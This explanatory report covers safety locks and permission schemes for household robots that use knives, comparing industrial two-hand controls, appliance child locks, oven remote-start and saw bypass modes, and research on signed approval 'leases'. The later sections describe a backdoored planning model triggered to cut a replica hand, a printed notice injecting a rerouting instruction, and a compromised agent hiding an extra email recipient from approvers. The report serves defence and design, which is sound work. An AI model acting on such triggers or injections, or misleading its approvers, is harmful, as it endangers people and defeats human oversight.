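The closest equivalent for a kitchen robot would be two buttons fixed to the worktop and wired to the safety controller, which would let the knife move only while an adult held both. If a carrot starts to roll, the adult may reach out to steady it, as a press operator reaches in to straighten a crooked part, but letting go of the button would stop the knife. With a stopping time of 0.3 seconds and open buttons, the older allowance puts the buttons 73 centimetres from the blade. A typical worktop is only about 60 centimetres deep, so the buttons would have to go to one side of the chopping board.

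Another advantage of the two-button design is that a robot with humanlike hands would find it harder to operate without a person. The robot could press a single button on the worktop, and the safety controller couldn't distinguish its finger from a person's. But it can't easily hold down two separated buttons while gripping a knife in one hand. The standard's protections against improper use assume human arms, though, so a manufacturer would have to test them again with the robot's elbows and reach.

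A robot also lacks the fixed danger point of a press. If the knife can move towards the adult at 250 millimetres per second while the arm is stopping, it covers up to 75 millimetres in 0.3 seconds, so the buttons have to be that much further away. For this distance to protect the adult, the safety controller would also have to keep the knife within a fixed region around the board. The adult could not carry the buttons around on a handset. ISO excludes from its distance rules any two-hand control that a person can move too close to the hazard without tools. For portable controls on presses, ISSA calls for measures such as a heavy stand, lockable castors and a spacer that maintains the distance.

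The control would not protect anyone else in the kitchen, including the five-year-old. As with an enabling switch, the child's safety would depend on how soon the adult noticed and let go. The distance formula does not cover this case, because ISO wrote it for people aged 14 and over and excluded running, jumping and falling, which are ordinary ways for a child to enter a kitchen. Even if the buttons work well, that does not settle whether an adult may accept this risk for the rest of the household.

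Two-hand operation would also exclude some of the people who would benefit most from a robot that can cut food. Someone who has lost the use of one arm after a stroke could not unlock the knife. A screen around the cutting board, open only towards the robot, might serve such a person better. It would keep out both the child's hands and the adult's without requiring anyone to hold down a control.

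### How often people bypass protective devices

All of these calculations assume that the device still works as its designer intended. The best-known estimate of bypassing comes from a survey that the German accident insurers published in 2006. It is widely quoted as finding that about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines were bypassed permanently or some of the time. The survey covers one industry in one country and depends on what people know and are willing to report. Even if the true share were half as large, bypassing would still be far more common than the electrical failures that performance levels are meant to limit.

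Injury reports give a different view. In the United States, employers have to report injuries that occur at the point where a mechanical power press closes. OSHA's *29 CFR 1910.217(g) Mechanical Power Press Point of Operation Injury Reports* lists 109 reports for 2000 and the cause given for each:

| Reported cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Accidental trip of the press | 40 |
| Safety device not used | 34 |
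| Safety device bypassed | 16 |
| Press repeated its stroke | 8 |
| Safeguard failed or was badly adjusted | 7 |
| Brake failure | 2 |
| Unknown | 2 |

Someone had bypassed the device in 15% of these cases, and nobody was using it in another 31%. These two groups make up 50 of the 109 reports, while failed or badly adjusted safeguards and faulty brakes account for nine. On these presses, people not using the protection therefore mattered more than faults in the equipment.

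The figures do not show how likely a bypassed press is to injure someone, because OSHA counts injuries, not presses. If operators bypass devices on a third of all presses but only 15% of injuries involve bypassing, the practice would look less dangerous than usually thought. If they bypass devices on 2% of presses, it would look much more dangerous. The reports also don't distinguish a device an operator disabled that morning from one a supervisor had left disabled for years.

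### Why they do it

The injury reports give the cause of an accident but not the operator's motive. The design of the presses suggests some likely motives, and the most obvious is saving time. An operator with a foot pedal can start the stroke as soon as both hands are clear of the die, while an operator with palm buttons must first move both hands to the buttons. If that takes one extra second and a worker stamps 3,000 parts in a shift, it takes up 50 minutes of the shift. The pedal is more dangerous, because the operator can press it by accident while their hands are still in the die. But they may never have an accident, and they notice the time lost to the buttons every day.

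Physical strain is another plausible motive. The debate over hand speed shows that a safer distance can mean leaning forward thousands of times a shift, and an operator with an aching back has a reason to move the buttons closer. Some jobs cannot be done with the normal protection in place. For example, a fitter may have to watch a misaligned part while the machine moves, but the guard may block the view or stop the machine. If the manufacturer has provided no approved way to do that job, the fitter will probably bypass the guard.

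In each case the device obstructs legitimate work that someone has to do, and the person it obstructs can usually disable it. The same pressure leads software users to switch off prompts. Training and warnings don't remove that pressure, because operators may understand the danger and still need to finish their parts.

### Removing the reason to bypass

Standards address this partly by making devices harder to defeat. ISO requires designers of two-hand controls to guard against operation with one hand, a hand and the elbow of the same arm, the forearms, or one hand and another part of the body, and it provides a measurement test for this. The rule that the operator must release both buttons before a restart serves the same purpose. ISSA adds a checklist for press users and inspectors, which includes whether the control is easy to bypass and whether the stroke stops when someone releases a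 button.

The 2013 edition of ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks (devices that stop a machine when someone opens a guard), also requires the designer to consider whether people will have a reason to defeat the interlock. The designer has to remove that reason if possible, for example by providing a special operating mode for setup or fault-finding. If a motive remains, the designer has to make the interlock harder to defeat. The European standards body CEN published a new edition in March 2025, according to IBF Solutions. Manual modes on industrial robots follow the same logic, since a technician who is allowed to run the arm at reduced speed inside the fence has less reason to disable the fence.

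A household would have at least as much reason to bypass a two-hand control, since the control, like an enabling switch, keeps an adult beside the robot. Fewer people would be there to prevent it, because a home has no safety officer to check the buttons each month and the person who would disable them is also the owner. The safety controller could replace part of this inspection by refusing to unlock the knife unless it had registered both buttons as released since the last use. But an owner who finds the control unbearable can also ask for software that removes it, or buy a competitor's robot without it.

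A manufacturer would do better to reduce the number of jobs that need the control. ISSA describes inherently safe design as avoiding hazards through the design of the machine itself. For the carrots, that could mean an enclosed slicer with a feed opening too narrow for a child's fingers. The robot would load it and press the lid, the blade would never be exposed, and the adult could leave the room. The two-hand control would then be needed only for food that does not fit in the slicer. If the adult had to stand at the buttons once a week instead of at every meal, they would have much less reason to get rid of them.

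## Child locks, remote-start buttons and bypass keys on household machines

Ovens, hobs and table saws can burn down a house or take off a finger, and people use them at home without training or supervision. They therefore need locks that an ordinary adult can open several times a day but a small child can't. The lock on a household robot's knife would have to meet the same requirement.

### Child locks

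On an electric oven or hob, the child lock is usually a function of the control panel. An adult typically holds down a marked key for a few seconds to lock the panel and holds it again to unlock it. Unlocking makes every ring and heat setting available to anyone standing there. *LG Recalls Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2025), a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, describes such a lock on LG's ranges, which combine an oven and a hob. The lock disables the heating elements while nobody is using the range.

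The lock stops a toddler who presses keys at random, but it requires no code, so an older child who has watched a parent hold down the key can unlock it.

On many hobs the child lock also stays off until somebody turns it on again. If a family cooks three times a day and forgets to lock the hob after one meal in fifty, it stays unlocked after about 22 meals a year. Some hobs avoid this by locking automatically when switched off. Automatic locking is the better model for a robot, because nobody has to remember to lock a hazardous capability such as using a knife.

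### Testing a lock on children and adults

A child lock can fail by letting a child in or by keeping an adult out, and making it stiffer reduces the first failure but increases the second. US regulators measure both for packages of medicines and other hazardous household substances.

CPSC's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) begins with a group of 50 children aged 42 to 51 months: 30% are 42 to 44 months old, 40% are 45 to 48 and 30% are 49 to 51. In a familiar place such as their nursery school, a tester hands two children identical closed packages and gives them five minutes to open them. The children may bang the package, pry at it, talk and watch each other. If either child hasn't opened the package, the tester opens another one in front of them at normal speed, without explaining how. The children then try for five more minutes, and the tester tells them they can use their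 teeth if they haven't tried that.

CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs* gives the pass marks. At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten. If the result from the first 50 children is unclear, the tester adds another group of 50, up to a total of 200:

| Children tested so far | Passes with at most (5 min / 10 min) | Fails with at least (5 min / 10 min) |
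|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 / 5 openings | 11 / 15 openings |
| 100 | 10 / 15 | 19 / 25 |
| 150 | 18 / 25 | 26 / 35 |
| 200 | 30 / 40 | 31 / 41 |

The early limits are stricter to allow for luck in a small group. If a fifth of all children this age could open a package within ten minutes, the package would have at most about a 5% chance of passing on the first 50 children.

The adult panel consists of 100 people aged 50 to 70. Half are 60 or over, and 70% are women. Each adult has five minutes to open and close the package using only the printed instructions, then one minute to open and close an identical one. At least 90% must open the first package, then open and properly close the second.

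Until 1995, the adults who tested child-resistant packaging were 18 to 45 years old. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced them with the older panel. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which adopted the revised test for pesticides, agreed with CPSC that more people would buy and properly use packages that were easier to open. Older people who struggle with a cap may leave it off, and the open bottle then doesn't protect children. Factory workers bypass press controls for much the same reason.

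A robot manufacturer could test an unlock button in the same way, but it would have to change the panels of children. The oldest child in the packaging test is four years and three months old, younger than the five-year-old in the carrot example. The children in the test see one demonstration, while a child at home might watch an adult unlock the knife every evening for a year. Under the present rules, a package can pass even if one child in five opens it within ten minutes. That is a weak result for the only lock on a knife, though it may be acceptable for a bottle in a high cupboard, where the cap is a second barrier.

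The 90% figure for adults also leaves out the people with the weakest hands. CPSC excludes anyone with an obvious disability. Adults who can't open the package in the first five minutes then try two ordinary containers, one with a screw cap and one with a snap lid, and those who can't open and close each within a minute aren't counted. This would probably exclude someone with severe arthritis, who has more reason than most to want a robot that chops vegetables.

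### Starts that need two actions

A second kind of control requires two actions from the user. According to Intertek, a product-testing company, the US safety standard UL 858 requires at least two operations to switch on a ring of an electric range. On Samsung's ranges, the user pushes the knob in and then turns it, and it won't turn unless it is pressed in. The two actions unlock only that ring, and both are needed again to restart it after it has been turned off.

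SawStop's *CTS Owner's Manual* (2022) covers a compact table saw, which has a circular blade projecting through a flat table. The user turns on the main switch, waits while the saw checks its safety system, which normally takes no more than 15 seconds, and then pulls out a paddle to spin the blade. If the paddle is already out when the power comes on, the user must push it back in before the motor will start, so a saw that loses power during a cut doesn't restart by itself when the power returns.

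Both designs require two actions to prevent accidental starts, which works only if the same accident is unlikely to cause both. They aren't meant to stop someone who wants to start the machine, and even a four-year-old can push and turn a knob. To keep other people from using the saw, the owner can put a padlock through slots beside the main switch.

Suppose one bump in a thousand pushes a knob in far enough, and one in a thousand would turn it. If the two events were independent, one bump in a million would light the ring. But a hip that leans on a knob and slides along it does both at once. If half the bumps that push the knob in also turn it, one bump in 2,000 lights the ring, which is 500 times as often. Two-hand controls avoid most of this problem because their buttons are far apart.

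### Ranges switched on by people and pets

Samsung and LG both recalled ranges because of knobs on the front, where a passing hip or a dog's paws can reach them. CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Slide-In Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2024) gives details of the first recall, and CPSC announced the LG recall six months later.

| | Samsung, August 2024 | LG, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges recalled | about 1,120,905 | about 500,000 |
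| Reports of accidental activation | over 300 | at least 86 |
| Fires | about 250 | more than 28 |
| Fires with extensive damage | at least 18 | at least 5 |
| Injuries | about 40 | at least 8 |
| Fires in which pets died | 7 | 3 |
| Main remedy | free knob locks or covers | free warning label |

The reports amount to about 2.7 for every 10,000 Samsung ranges and 1.7 for every 10,000 LG ranges, over sales periods of roughly a decade. The true rate of accidental activation is probably much higher. The Samsung ranges had about five fires for every six reports, which suggests that people seldom report a ring they turned off in time. The LG ranges had about one fire for every three reports, but this doesn't show that they were safer, because Samsung collected the reports about its own ranges while CPSC received those about LG's.

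The problem went beyond these two companies. CBS News reported CPSC data on 338 accidental activations of ranges and cooktops from 10 manufacturers between 2018 and May 2024. Two of the incidents were fatal, and 31 caused other injuries. Both gas and electric ranges were affected.

Meeting the standard did not prevent these accidents. Samsung states that its knobs comply with international requirements for two-step activation, but accepts that a person or pet can still turn one on by pushing and turning hard enough. Revising the standards has been slow. In June 2020, participants in a discussion of accidental activation on gas ranges agreed to collect data on how hard a knob is to push, according to a record by CPSC engineer Chen Su (*CSA Front Mounted Burner Control Task Force*, 2020). Five years later, a task group was due to discuss possible changes to the gas and electric standards, according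 to CPSC's *Staff meeting with Independent/Joint Task Group on Range Knobs* (2025).

Samsung's remedy is the stronger of the two because a cover or lock physically blocks the knob, but owners have to request and install it. Owners of Wi-Fi models can also turn on a phone alert for when a burner comes on, which helps only if somebody sees the message and can get to the kitchen. LG's remedy is a label reminding owners to use the control lock their ranges already had. Owners who forgot about the lock for years may also stop noticing the label within weeks. In a 2023 proposal on table saws, CPSC had argued that warnings are less effective than removing a hazard or guarding people from it.

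A similar accident could happen with a robot's knife if someone unlocked it by sitting on a phone. Pressing the unlock should therefore never start a cut, and the robot should also need a request to slice something. One bump is unlikely to cause both, because they are less alike than pushing and turning a knob. However, the request passes through the model, so if the model mistakes a conversation about dinner for an instruction, one accidental press is enough to allow a cut.

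### Remote-start buttons on ovens

Many Wi-Fi ovens let the owner start them from a phone, but only after someone has enabled this at the oven. On a Samsung range, the owner closes the oven door and taps the Smart Control button, which the company describes as a safety measure to confirm that the oven is ready. The tap makes the app's start command available but doesn't start any heating, much as an enabling switch on an industrial robot permits motion without causing it.

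LG ties permission for a remote start more closely to an inspection. According to *Remote Start*, a page from an LG oven manual, the owner opens the door, checks that the oven is empty and closes it. They then have 30 seconds to turn the knob to the remote-start position, or they have to open and close the door again. Somebody who has just opened the door would probably have seen a plastic chopping board left inside, though the oven can't detect whether they looked. LG also tells owners not to put food in before or during a remote start, which leaves preheating as the main use.

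On Sub-Zero Group's Wolf ranges, the owner permits remote starting by selecting the remote feature on the control panel, then opening and closing the oven door. According to the company's *Wolf Dual Fuel Range Remote Ready Setup with App*, this permission never times out, but opening the door again or touching any button on the panel cancels it. An owner could therefore prepare the oven on Monday and start it from work on Thursday.

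An owner's permission to start the oven remotely can stay valid for days, because nobody can put anything inside without opening the door. It becomes outdated only if something changes outside the oven, such as a toddler leaning against the glass. Sub-Zero Group's *Induction Range Remote Ready Setup with App* tells owners to enable the feature before each use and lists grilling and self-cleaning among the modes they have to start at the range rather than remotely.

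A permission meant for one use can easily become a standing setting. In the forum thread *Why cant I turn on my Samsung oven with SmartThins app?*, one user describes an oven on which a single press keeps remote control available until the next power cut, though this is only one person's account of one model. The user also points out that having to walk to the oven is hard on disabled people, which might be a reason for a manufacturer to let the permission last so long.

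An oven's remote-start button mainly stops people outside the house from turning the oven on. A thief with the owner's phone cannot start the oven unless someone has already pressed the button. A child at home can press the button but also needs the app to start the oven.

A robot manufacturer could copy the rule that opening the oven door cancels the permission. A sensor on the kitchen door could end the robot's permission to use a knife whenever somebody comes in. This would work less well than the oven rule, which is effective because an oven is a closed box with one opening and the owner can see all of it in a second. Many kitchens have no door, and a child may already be under the table when the owner gives permission.

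### Bypass mode on table saws

Some table saws detect flesh by putting a small electrical signal on the blade, and a brake stops the blade when contact with skin changes that signal. SawStop says the blade on its compact saw stops in about 3 to 5 milliseconds. For CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), staff pushed an artificial finger into the blade of another SawStop model at 1 metre per second, which left cuts 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep.

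Very wet wood also conducts electricity, as do aluminium and mirrors, so the saw can mistake them for a hand. The user knows that the object is a plank and can turn the protection off. On the compact saw, this takes both hands:

1. The user turns on the main switch and waits for a steady green light.
2. They turn the bypass switch as far as it goes and hold it there against a spring.
3. With the other hand, they pull out the start paddle, and the blade begins to spin.
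4. They release the bypass switch, which springs back. A slowly flashing green light shows that the brake is off.
5. After the cut, they push the paddle in. The brake is active again at the next ordinary start.

SawStop's *Using the Saw in Bypass Mode* describes a removable key on a larger saw. The user must hold the key turned for at least a second before pulling the paddle, and for at least another second after the motor starts. If they let go too early, the motor stops and they must start over. Bypass mode can't override a fault, so nobody can use it to run a saw with a damaged brake. Owners can keep other people out of bypass mode by removing the key or, on the compact saw, by putting a padlock through the switch.

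This control resembles a robot unlock more closely than a child lock does, because a person deliberately supplies information the machine lacks and the permission ends automatically. But its scope is poorly limited, since bypass mode lasts until the blade stops, regardless of how long that takes or what the user cuts. If someone saws several damp boards and then a dry one without stopping the blade, the protection stays off for the dry board, which didn't need the bypass.

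The saw's bypass mode also removes the protection completely, whereas a robot unlock would replace one set of limits with another. The saw still senses contact and displays a code if the brake would have fired, but it does not stop the blade.

It is unclear how often owners use bypass mode when they don't need it. In 2023 CPSC proposed requiring all new table saws to limit a cut to 3.5 millimetres in a test like the one above. Emergency departments treated an estimated 30,000 blade injuries in 2021. Some commenters on an earlier version of the proposal predicted that owners would modify their saws to avoid false stops. CPSC replied that most would have little or no reason to, because it didn't expect the system to interfere with normal use, but it gave no data on what owners do.

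Blade guards have a less encouraging record. The Power Tool Institute, a trade association, analysed 299 table-saw accidents from 2007 to 2015. About 35% involved saws with the newer modular guards, and more than half of those users had taken the guard off before the accident. These figures cover only people who were hurt, so they don't show how common it is to remove the guard. The guards can block the view of the blade and have to come off for some cuts, so users had a practical reason to remove them.

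Flesh detection gets in the way much less, so CPSC's answer is plausible for someone who cuts dry wood. Someone with a stack of damp timber has a strong reason to start every cut in bypass mode, because every false stop means fitting a new brake cartridge. SawStop recommends drying wet treated wood first, but that typically takes 24 hours, while turning on bypass mode takes a few seconds. CPSC (2025) withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, so it never became a rule.

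### When the unlocked machine can move

A child lock sorts people by ability. Its design is based on the assumption that anyone who can open it also understands the danger of hot rings, and it leaves every later judgement to that person. The packaging test is based on the same assumption, since the tester tells the adults to open the package but doesn't check whether they would leave it closed with a toddler beside them.

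A child lock on a hob tests grip and memory. This works fairly well because the adult who unlocks the hob usually does the cooking, and can see the pan and turn down the heat. When an adult unlocks a robot's knife, the robot does the cutting. The adult has to judge in advance what the robot will do and who will come near it while it cuts, and a test of grip and memory barely measures that judgment.

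A robot can also carry the hazard to another room. A fire on a range may spread through a house, but the range stays where it is, and a smoke alarm may warn people in other rooms. A robot moving at half a metre per second could carry a knife to a bedroom 15 metres away in 30 seconds without setting off a smoke alarm. This is another reason to limit unlocked knife use to a fixed region around the chopping board.

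Relocking is also harder with a robot. Locking a hob turns off the heating elements and the rings cool down, but a robot may still be holding a sharp knife when its permission expires. Because the safety controller can't recognise a knife, it might then apply its ordinary limits and let the robot carry the knife out of the kitchen.

SawStop's saws avoid a similar problem by returning to normal only after they detect that the blade has stopped. A robot manufacturer could fit the knife block with a switch that closes when the knife is back in its slot. The safety controller would then keep the robot at the worktop until the switch closed, even if the ten minutes had run out.

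## How an approval becomes a limited permission to move

A switch in the knife block lets the safety controller detect when the robot has put the knife away. The controller also needs a reliable signal that cutting may begin, and a set of limits to apply until the knife is back in the block. An adult gives approval in words ("yes, slice the carrots"), so software has to translate it into the positions, forces and times that the controller works with, without giving the model a chance to alter the decision.

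The result of that translation is a lease, a machine-checkable permission that expires and covers one approved action. For the carrots, the process has six steps:

1. The model proposes to slice four carrots with the small knife.
2. Trusted code, which the model cannot change, turns the proposal into a fixed description.
3. The adult reads that description on a screen the model cannot write to, and approves it.
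4. The adult's device signs the description, which creates the lease.
5. The safety controller checks the lease and loads the limits for the job.
6. The ability relocks when the job ends, the time runs out or somebody withdraws permission.

Nobody appears to sell a home robot that does all this. Researchers have built most of the steps separately and tested them mainly in simulation or on software agents that send emails and payments.

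### Keeping the permission outside the model

*AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes how researchers at Binghamton University in New York tampered with a language model that planned tasks for a fruit-slicing robot, so that a hidden trigger made the robot cut a replica of a human hand. A household would have little chance of noticing the tampering if the robot sliced fruit normally until the trigger appeared. If the same model could also unlock the knife, the lock would give no protection.

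A model that nobody has tampered with can still take instructions from the wrong source. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that has permission to carry medicine to Station 101. Its camera captures a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and deliveries should go to Station 103, and the model changes the plan. The notice may be genuine and the new route safe, but nobody with authority approved the change.

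AuthGuard-R, a proposed authorization layer, labels every value with its source. Only an authenticated operator or supervisor can set protected fields such as the object and the destination. Text the camera reads counts as an observation, and the model's output counts as a proposal. In a kitchen, a recipe on a packet could lead the model to propose thicker slices, but it could not authorize the robot to use a bigger knife.

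### Turning the proposal into a fixed description

Models can output the same plan as a sentence, code or a structured command. AuthGuard-R converts all of these into one format with separate fields for the type of action, the object, the start and end locations, the tool, and numbers such as speed, force and duration. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the software must reject the proposal or ask for clarification. It must not substitute the nearest similar object, so a request to "cut the veg" would not become permission to cut whatever is on the board.

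Some requests should never reach the adult, and others need a question first. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, built a filter called SafeGate for this purpose. A language model first looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards in the command, the surroundings and what the system knows about the user. It also lists missing information. Ordinary code then matches each hazard with a template that people have written, and applies these rules in order until one fits:

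| What the analysis found | Decision | Possible kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| A severe hazard that no condition can prevent | Reject | Throwing a knife to someone |
| A severe hazard that may or may not be preventable | Defer and ask | Cutting on a board that may be loose |
| A hazard with no template | Defer until somebody adds one | The first request to use a blowtorch |
| Missing information that is critical to safety | Defer and ask | Nobody has said where the child is |
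| A critical hazard that the model is unsure about | Defer and ask | Something beside the carrot may be a finger |
| None of these | Authorise | Fetching a towel |

A manufacturer could treat "authorise" as meaning only that a knife request is fit to show to the adult.

Obi and colleagues tested the filter on 230 written commands. It blocked all 100 unsafe ones and accepted 77 of the 83 safe ones. GPT-4o, the language model SafeGate used for its analysis, also blocked every unsafe command when prompted on its own, but it accepted only 52% of the safe ones. On this test, the added structure let the filter accept more safe commands but did not improve its blocking of unsafe ones.

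SafeGate did less well on the remaining commands, which were ambiguous. It deferred on only 28% of them, while GPT-4o alone deferred on 91%. The developers say that structured reasoning resolved some of the others, but a request for a knife with a child somewhere in the house belongs to this ambiguous group. SafeGate's fixed rules depend on the language model's output, so if the model doesn't list the child's whereabouts as unknown, no rule makes the robot ask.

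For each command it authorises, SafeGate also writes a contract with invariants that must hold throughout the task, guards that must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions that halt the robot. When the robot slices carrots, an invariant could keep the knife over the board, a guard could require the adult's approval before the robot takes the knife, and an abort condition could be a hand near the blade. The software checks the contract before and after each action. If the planner treats slicing four carrots as a single action, five minutes could pass between checks, so a knife also needs monitoring during the cut.

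### Two conditions for a meaningful approval

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets out two conditions for approvals in software agents that also suit a robot. An agent that an attacker has taken over must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action the system then carries out.

A button on a screen fails the first condition if the model's software can press it, as does a spoken "yes" that the model interprets. An approval for "kitchen work" fails the second, because the robot could use it for a different knife or task. European payment rules already require something similar for remote payments. The approval code must be linked to the amount and the recipient, the payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

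The same researchers audited ten software frameworks for building agents and could measure the second condition in eight approval mechanisms. Four failed it because someone with access to the paused task, or another part of the program, could change what ran after the approval.

The approver also has to see the fixed description instead of the model's own account. In one test, a compromised agent had permission to email a report to the user's boss and secretly added an outside recipient. The agent's summary omitted the extra recipient, and all 15 language models acting as approvers accepted it. When trusted code produced the summary from the actual command, all 15 refused. Across 23 such examples, switching to summaries from trusted code raised the share of attacks refused from 30% to 98%.

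The approvers in these experiments were language models or simulated people, so the figures do not measure how often a parent would notice a wrong knife. The clearer display also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, though mostly because the test messages contained obvious placeholder text.

Kodathala and colleagues also tested whether the screen should include the agent's explanation, clearly marked as untrusted. When a simulated approver always believed the explanation, attacks succeeded 54% of the time even on the trusted display. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. The explanation barely affected the 15 language models. For a household robot, leaving it out seems safer, since a friendly sentence is easier to read than a list of limits.

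It is less clear that the adult needs a separate device. A phone gave almost the same results as a trusted screen on the agent's own computer, but the researchers did not simulate an attack on that screen. If the computer that runs a robot's model also draws its display, a phone or a wall panel wired to the safety controller is a better choice. The software that draws the approval page must still be trustworthy, because the phone's security chip signs a code without showing what the code stands for.

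### A robot that shows its planned cut

A list of numbers is a poor way to describe where a knife will go. *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that holds an electric carving knife and shows each cut before making it.

A person places the meat in front of the arm, and a camera photographs it. The software separates meat from fat by colour and draws the planned cut on the photograph. The person can approve or reject the cut, or correct it by dragging, adding or deleting points on the line. The correction tool is useful because a rejection only sends the job back to the planner that made the mistake. The arm starts cutting after the person approves.

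Ten experts in meat processing and ten in robotics watched the system slice a pork loin into chops and trim the fat. The researchers showed them four versions:

- slicing with a manual emergency stop
- slicing with an automatic stop, triggered by a camera that detects hands or a force sensor on the knife
- trimming without showing the plan
- trimming with the plan on display and a measure of how confident the robot was in the finished cut

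The experts rated the automatic stop and the displayed plan higher for safety and usefulness, and 17 of the 20 preferred the automatic stop to the manual button. But when they ranked trimming with and without the displayed plan, the average ranks were similar. The study measured opinions, so it does not show whether people would catch a bad cut on the screen.

With this robot, an approval can also go out of date within seconds. The arm pauses when a hand enters the workspace and resumes once the hand has gone. If the person moved the meat in the meantime, the arm would apparently continue a cut planned for the old position. A lease could prevent this by ending whenever someone reaches in, so the robot has to take a new photograph and request approval again.

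### A lease for four carrots

Once the adult approves, their device signs the description. A digital signature is a number the device calculates from the description and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single digit of the description makes the check fail. The model can therefore carry the signed description, or lease, to the safety controller but can't raise the force limit undetected.

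Chepuri and Srivastava include the robot's identity, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits, an expiry time and a number that prevents reuse. Adapted to the kitchen, with illustrative values, a lease could look like this:

| Field | Value | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Lease number | Valid once | Safety controller's record of used numbers |
| Robot | This robot's serial number | Safety controller |
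| Approver | Key on the adult's phone | Signature check |
| Task | Slice four carrots | Ordinary software |
| Tool | Small knife from slot 2 | Switches in the knife block |
| Region | 30 × 20 cm board, up to 15 cm above it, and a fixed path to the block | Safety controller |
| Speed | At most 80 mm per second | Safety controller |
| Force | At most 40 newtons, over the board only | Safety controller |
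| Duration | Start within 60 seconds, stop after 10 minutes | Safety controller's clock |
| Stop conditions | Kitchen door opens, sensor detects a hand over the board, adult presses stop, or phone loses contact for 1 second | Inputs wired or securely linked to the safety controller |
| Response to a stop | Lift and hold if there is a hand over the board; otherwise lay the blade flat | Stored motions |
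| Relocking | Ordinary limits return when the knife is in slot 2 | Switch in slot 2 |

The right-hand column shows where the lease is weak. The safety controller can keep an arm inside a box, but it cannot recognise a carrot, so only ordinary software limits the task to carrots. The block can detect whether slot 2 is empty but not which knife is in it, so if someone has put the large knife there, the robot takes the wrong one. The force cap only stops the robot from forcing a stuck blade, so the region and the stop conditions have to protect people.

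The serial number matters because two robots can accept the same command but differ greatly in strength. A lease for a small kitchen robot should not work on a heavier one that the family buys later.

AuthGuard-R can also require more approvals as the risk rises. In the paper's example, moving through a public corridor requires one operator, entering a restricted area requires an operator and a supervisor, and disabling a safety interlock requires a set number of approvers from a larger group. Trusted code calculates the risk from the fixed description, so the model cannot lower it by describing a cleaver as a kitchen utensil. The scheme depends on having enough approvers available, which is often not the case in a home with one adult.

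An adult who cooks every evening will want to avoid approving each meal. Kodathala and colleagues include an "allow similar" option, which lets the approver choose which details may vary and within what bounds, while all others stay fixed. For example, the number of carrots might vary up to eight while the knife, region and force stay the same. The approval also expires and covers a limited number of uses. In their simulations, the option reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 20% to zero when the approver was fairly attentive. When the approver accepted 30% of requests without reading them, the success rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later requests.

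### How well the checks worked

To test AuthGuard-R, Chepuri and Srivastava gave two language models a signed mission and then showed them text meant to change it. In 120 trials each, Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed 23 actions outside the mission and the smaller Qwen2.5 7B proposed 86. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109. The authorization check worked equally well with both, which is a good reason to keep it separate from the model.

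The result is narrower than it looks from the numbers. The check follows fixed rules, so ten rejections of the same change of destination are little more evidence than one. The trials covered six types of deviation, one of which never occurred. The system judged written commands, so no robot moved. In a separate test, the check accepted all seven harmless actions, but seven are too few to show how often it would block legitimate work.

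A model can also grant a lease. In *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a separate decision model grants permission for one task, one action or one irreversible operation at a time. It scores each proposal for safety from 0 to 1, and the robot may proceed if the score exceeds a threshold. As in a human unlock, the planning model has no standing permission, but this is still autonomous relaxation because no person grants the permission.

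In the LEASH project's early tests, a single task needed ten or more permission checks. A fast model can answer that many requests during one job, but a parent would probably stop reading them. A person's lease therefore has to cover more than one movement. The lease for the carrots covers the whole job, which gives the robot more freedom between approvals.

### Tying the lease to the motion

Two motions can both be permitted in general even though the person approved only one. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a simulated 30-tonne excavator directed by a language model. Trusted software calculates the whole movement in advance and puts a digital fingerprint of it in the lease. If a different movement is substituted after approval, it won't match the fingerprint.

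Just before the excavator moves, the software carries out five checks and actions:

1. It verifies that the lease is authentic, unexpired and unused.
2. It compares the fingerprints of the action, the motion and the operator's current instructions with those in the lease.
3. It checks that the operator's permission still applies.
4. It measures whether the joints are close enough to their expected starting positions.
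5. It marks the lease as used and releases the motion.

During these steps the software blocks any change to the permissions, so a withdrawal cannot occur between the check and the start. In one test, the operator closed the dumping site half a second after approval, before the motion began. Three simpler systems still dumped the full load there. The new system held the load and waited for a fresh approval.

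The fourth step needs a tolerance because a machine settles slightly while it waits. An exact match would have blocked all 52 delayed starts in the tests. The excavator's tolerance *ρ* is

*ρ* = *m* − ½ *v* Δ*t*,

where *m* is the smallest margin between the planned motion and any joint or hydraulic limit, expressed as an angle. The software checks the motion only at separate points, so the second term subtracts half the distance that the fastest joint moves from one point to the next. Here *v* is that joint's speed and Δ*t* is the time between points. If the result is negative, the tolerance is zero.

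The calculation allowed 0.096 to 0.115 radians of drift, about 6 degrees, but the observed drift never exceeded 0.0033 radians. A kitchen robot could not use the same rule. On an arm 60 centimetres long, 0.096 radians at the shoulder would put a knife held at the end of the arm nearly 6 centimetres from its planned position, but the observed drift would move it only 2 millimetres. The formula protects the excavator's joints and cylinders, while a kitchen tolerance would have to depend on how close people's hands may be.

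Approving an exact motion also works better for some robots than others. The meat-cutting arm plans each cut before it moves, so its lease could contain the whole path. A vision-language-action model adjusts its motion as it goes, for example when a carrot rolls, so nobody can sign its five-minute path in advance. The carrot lease therefore limits the region, speed and force, and lets the model choose the strokes within those limits. A stricter design would have the robot plan one stroke at a time, with trusted code checking each stroke against the lease. This would slow the robot down but catch a stroke aimed at the edge of the board, where the adult's fingers are more likely to be.

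### Loading limits that engineers have already tested

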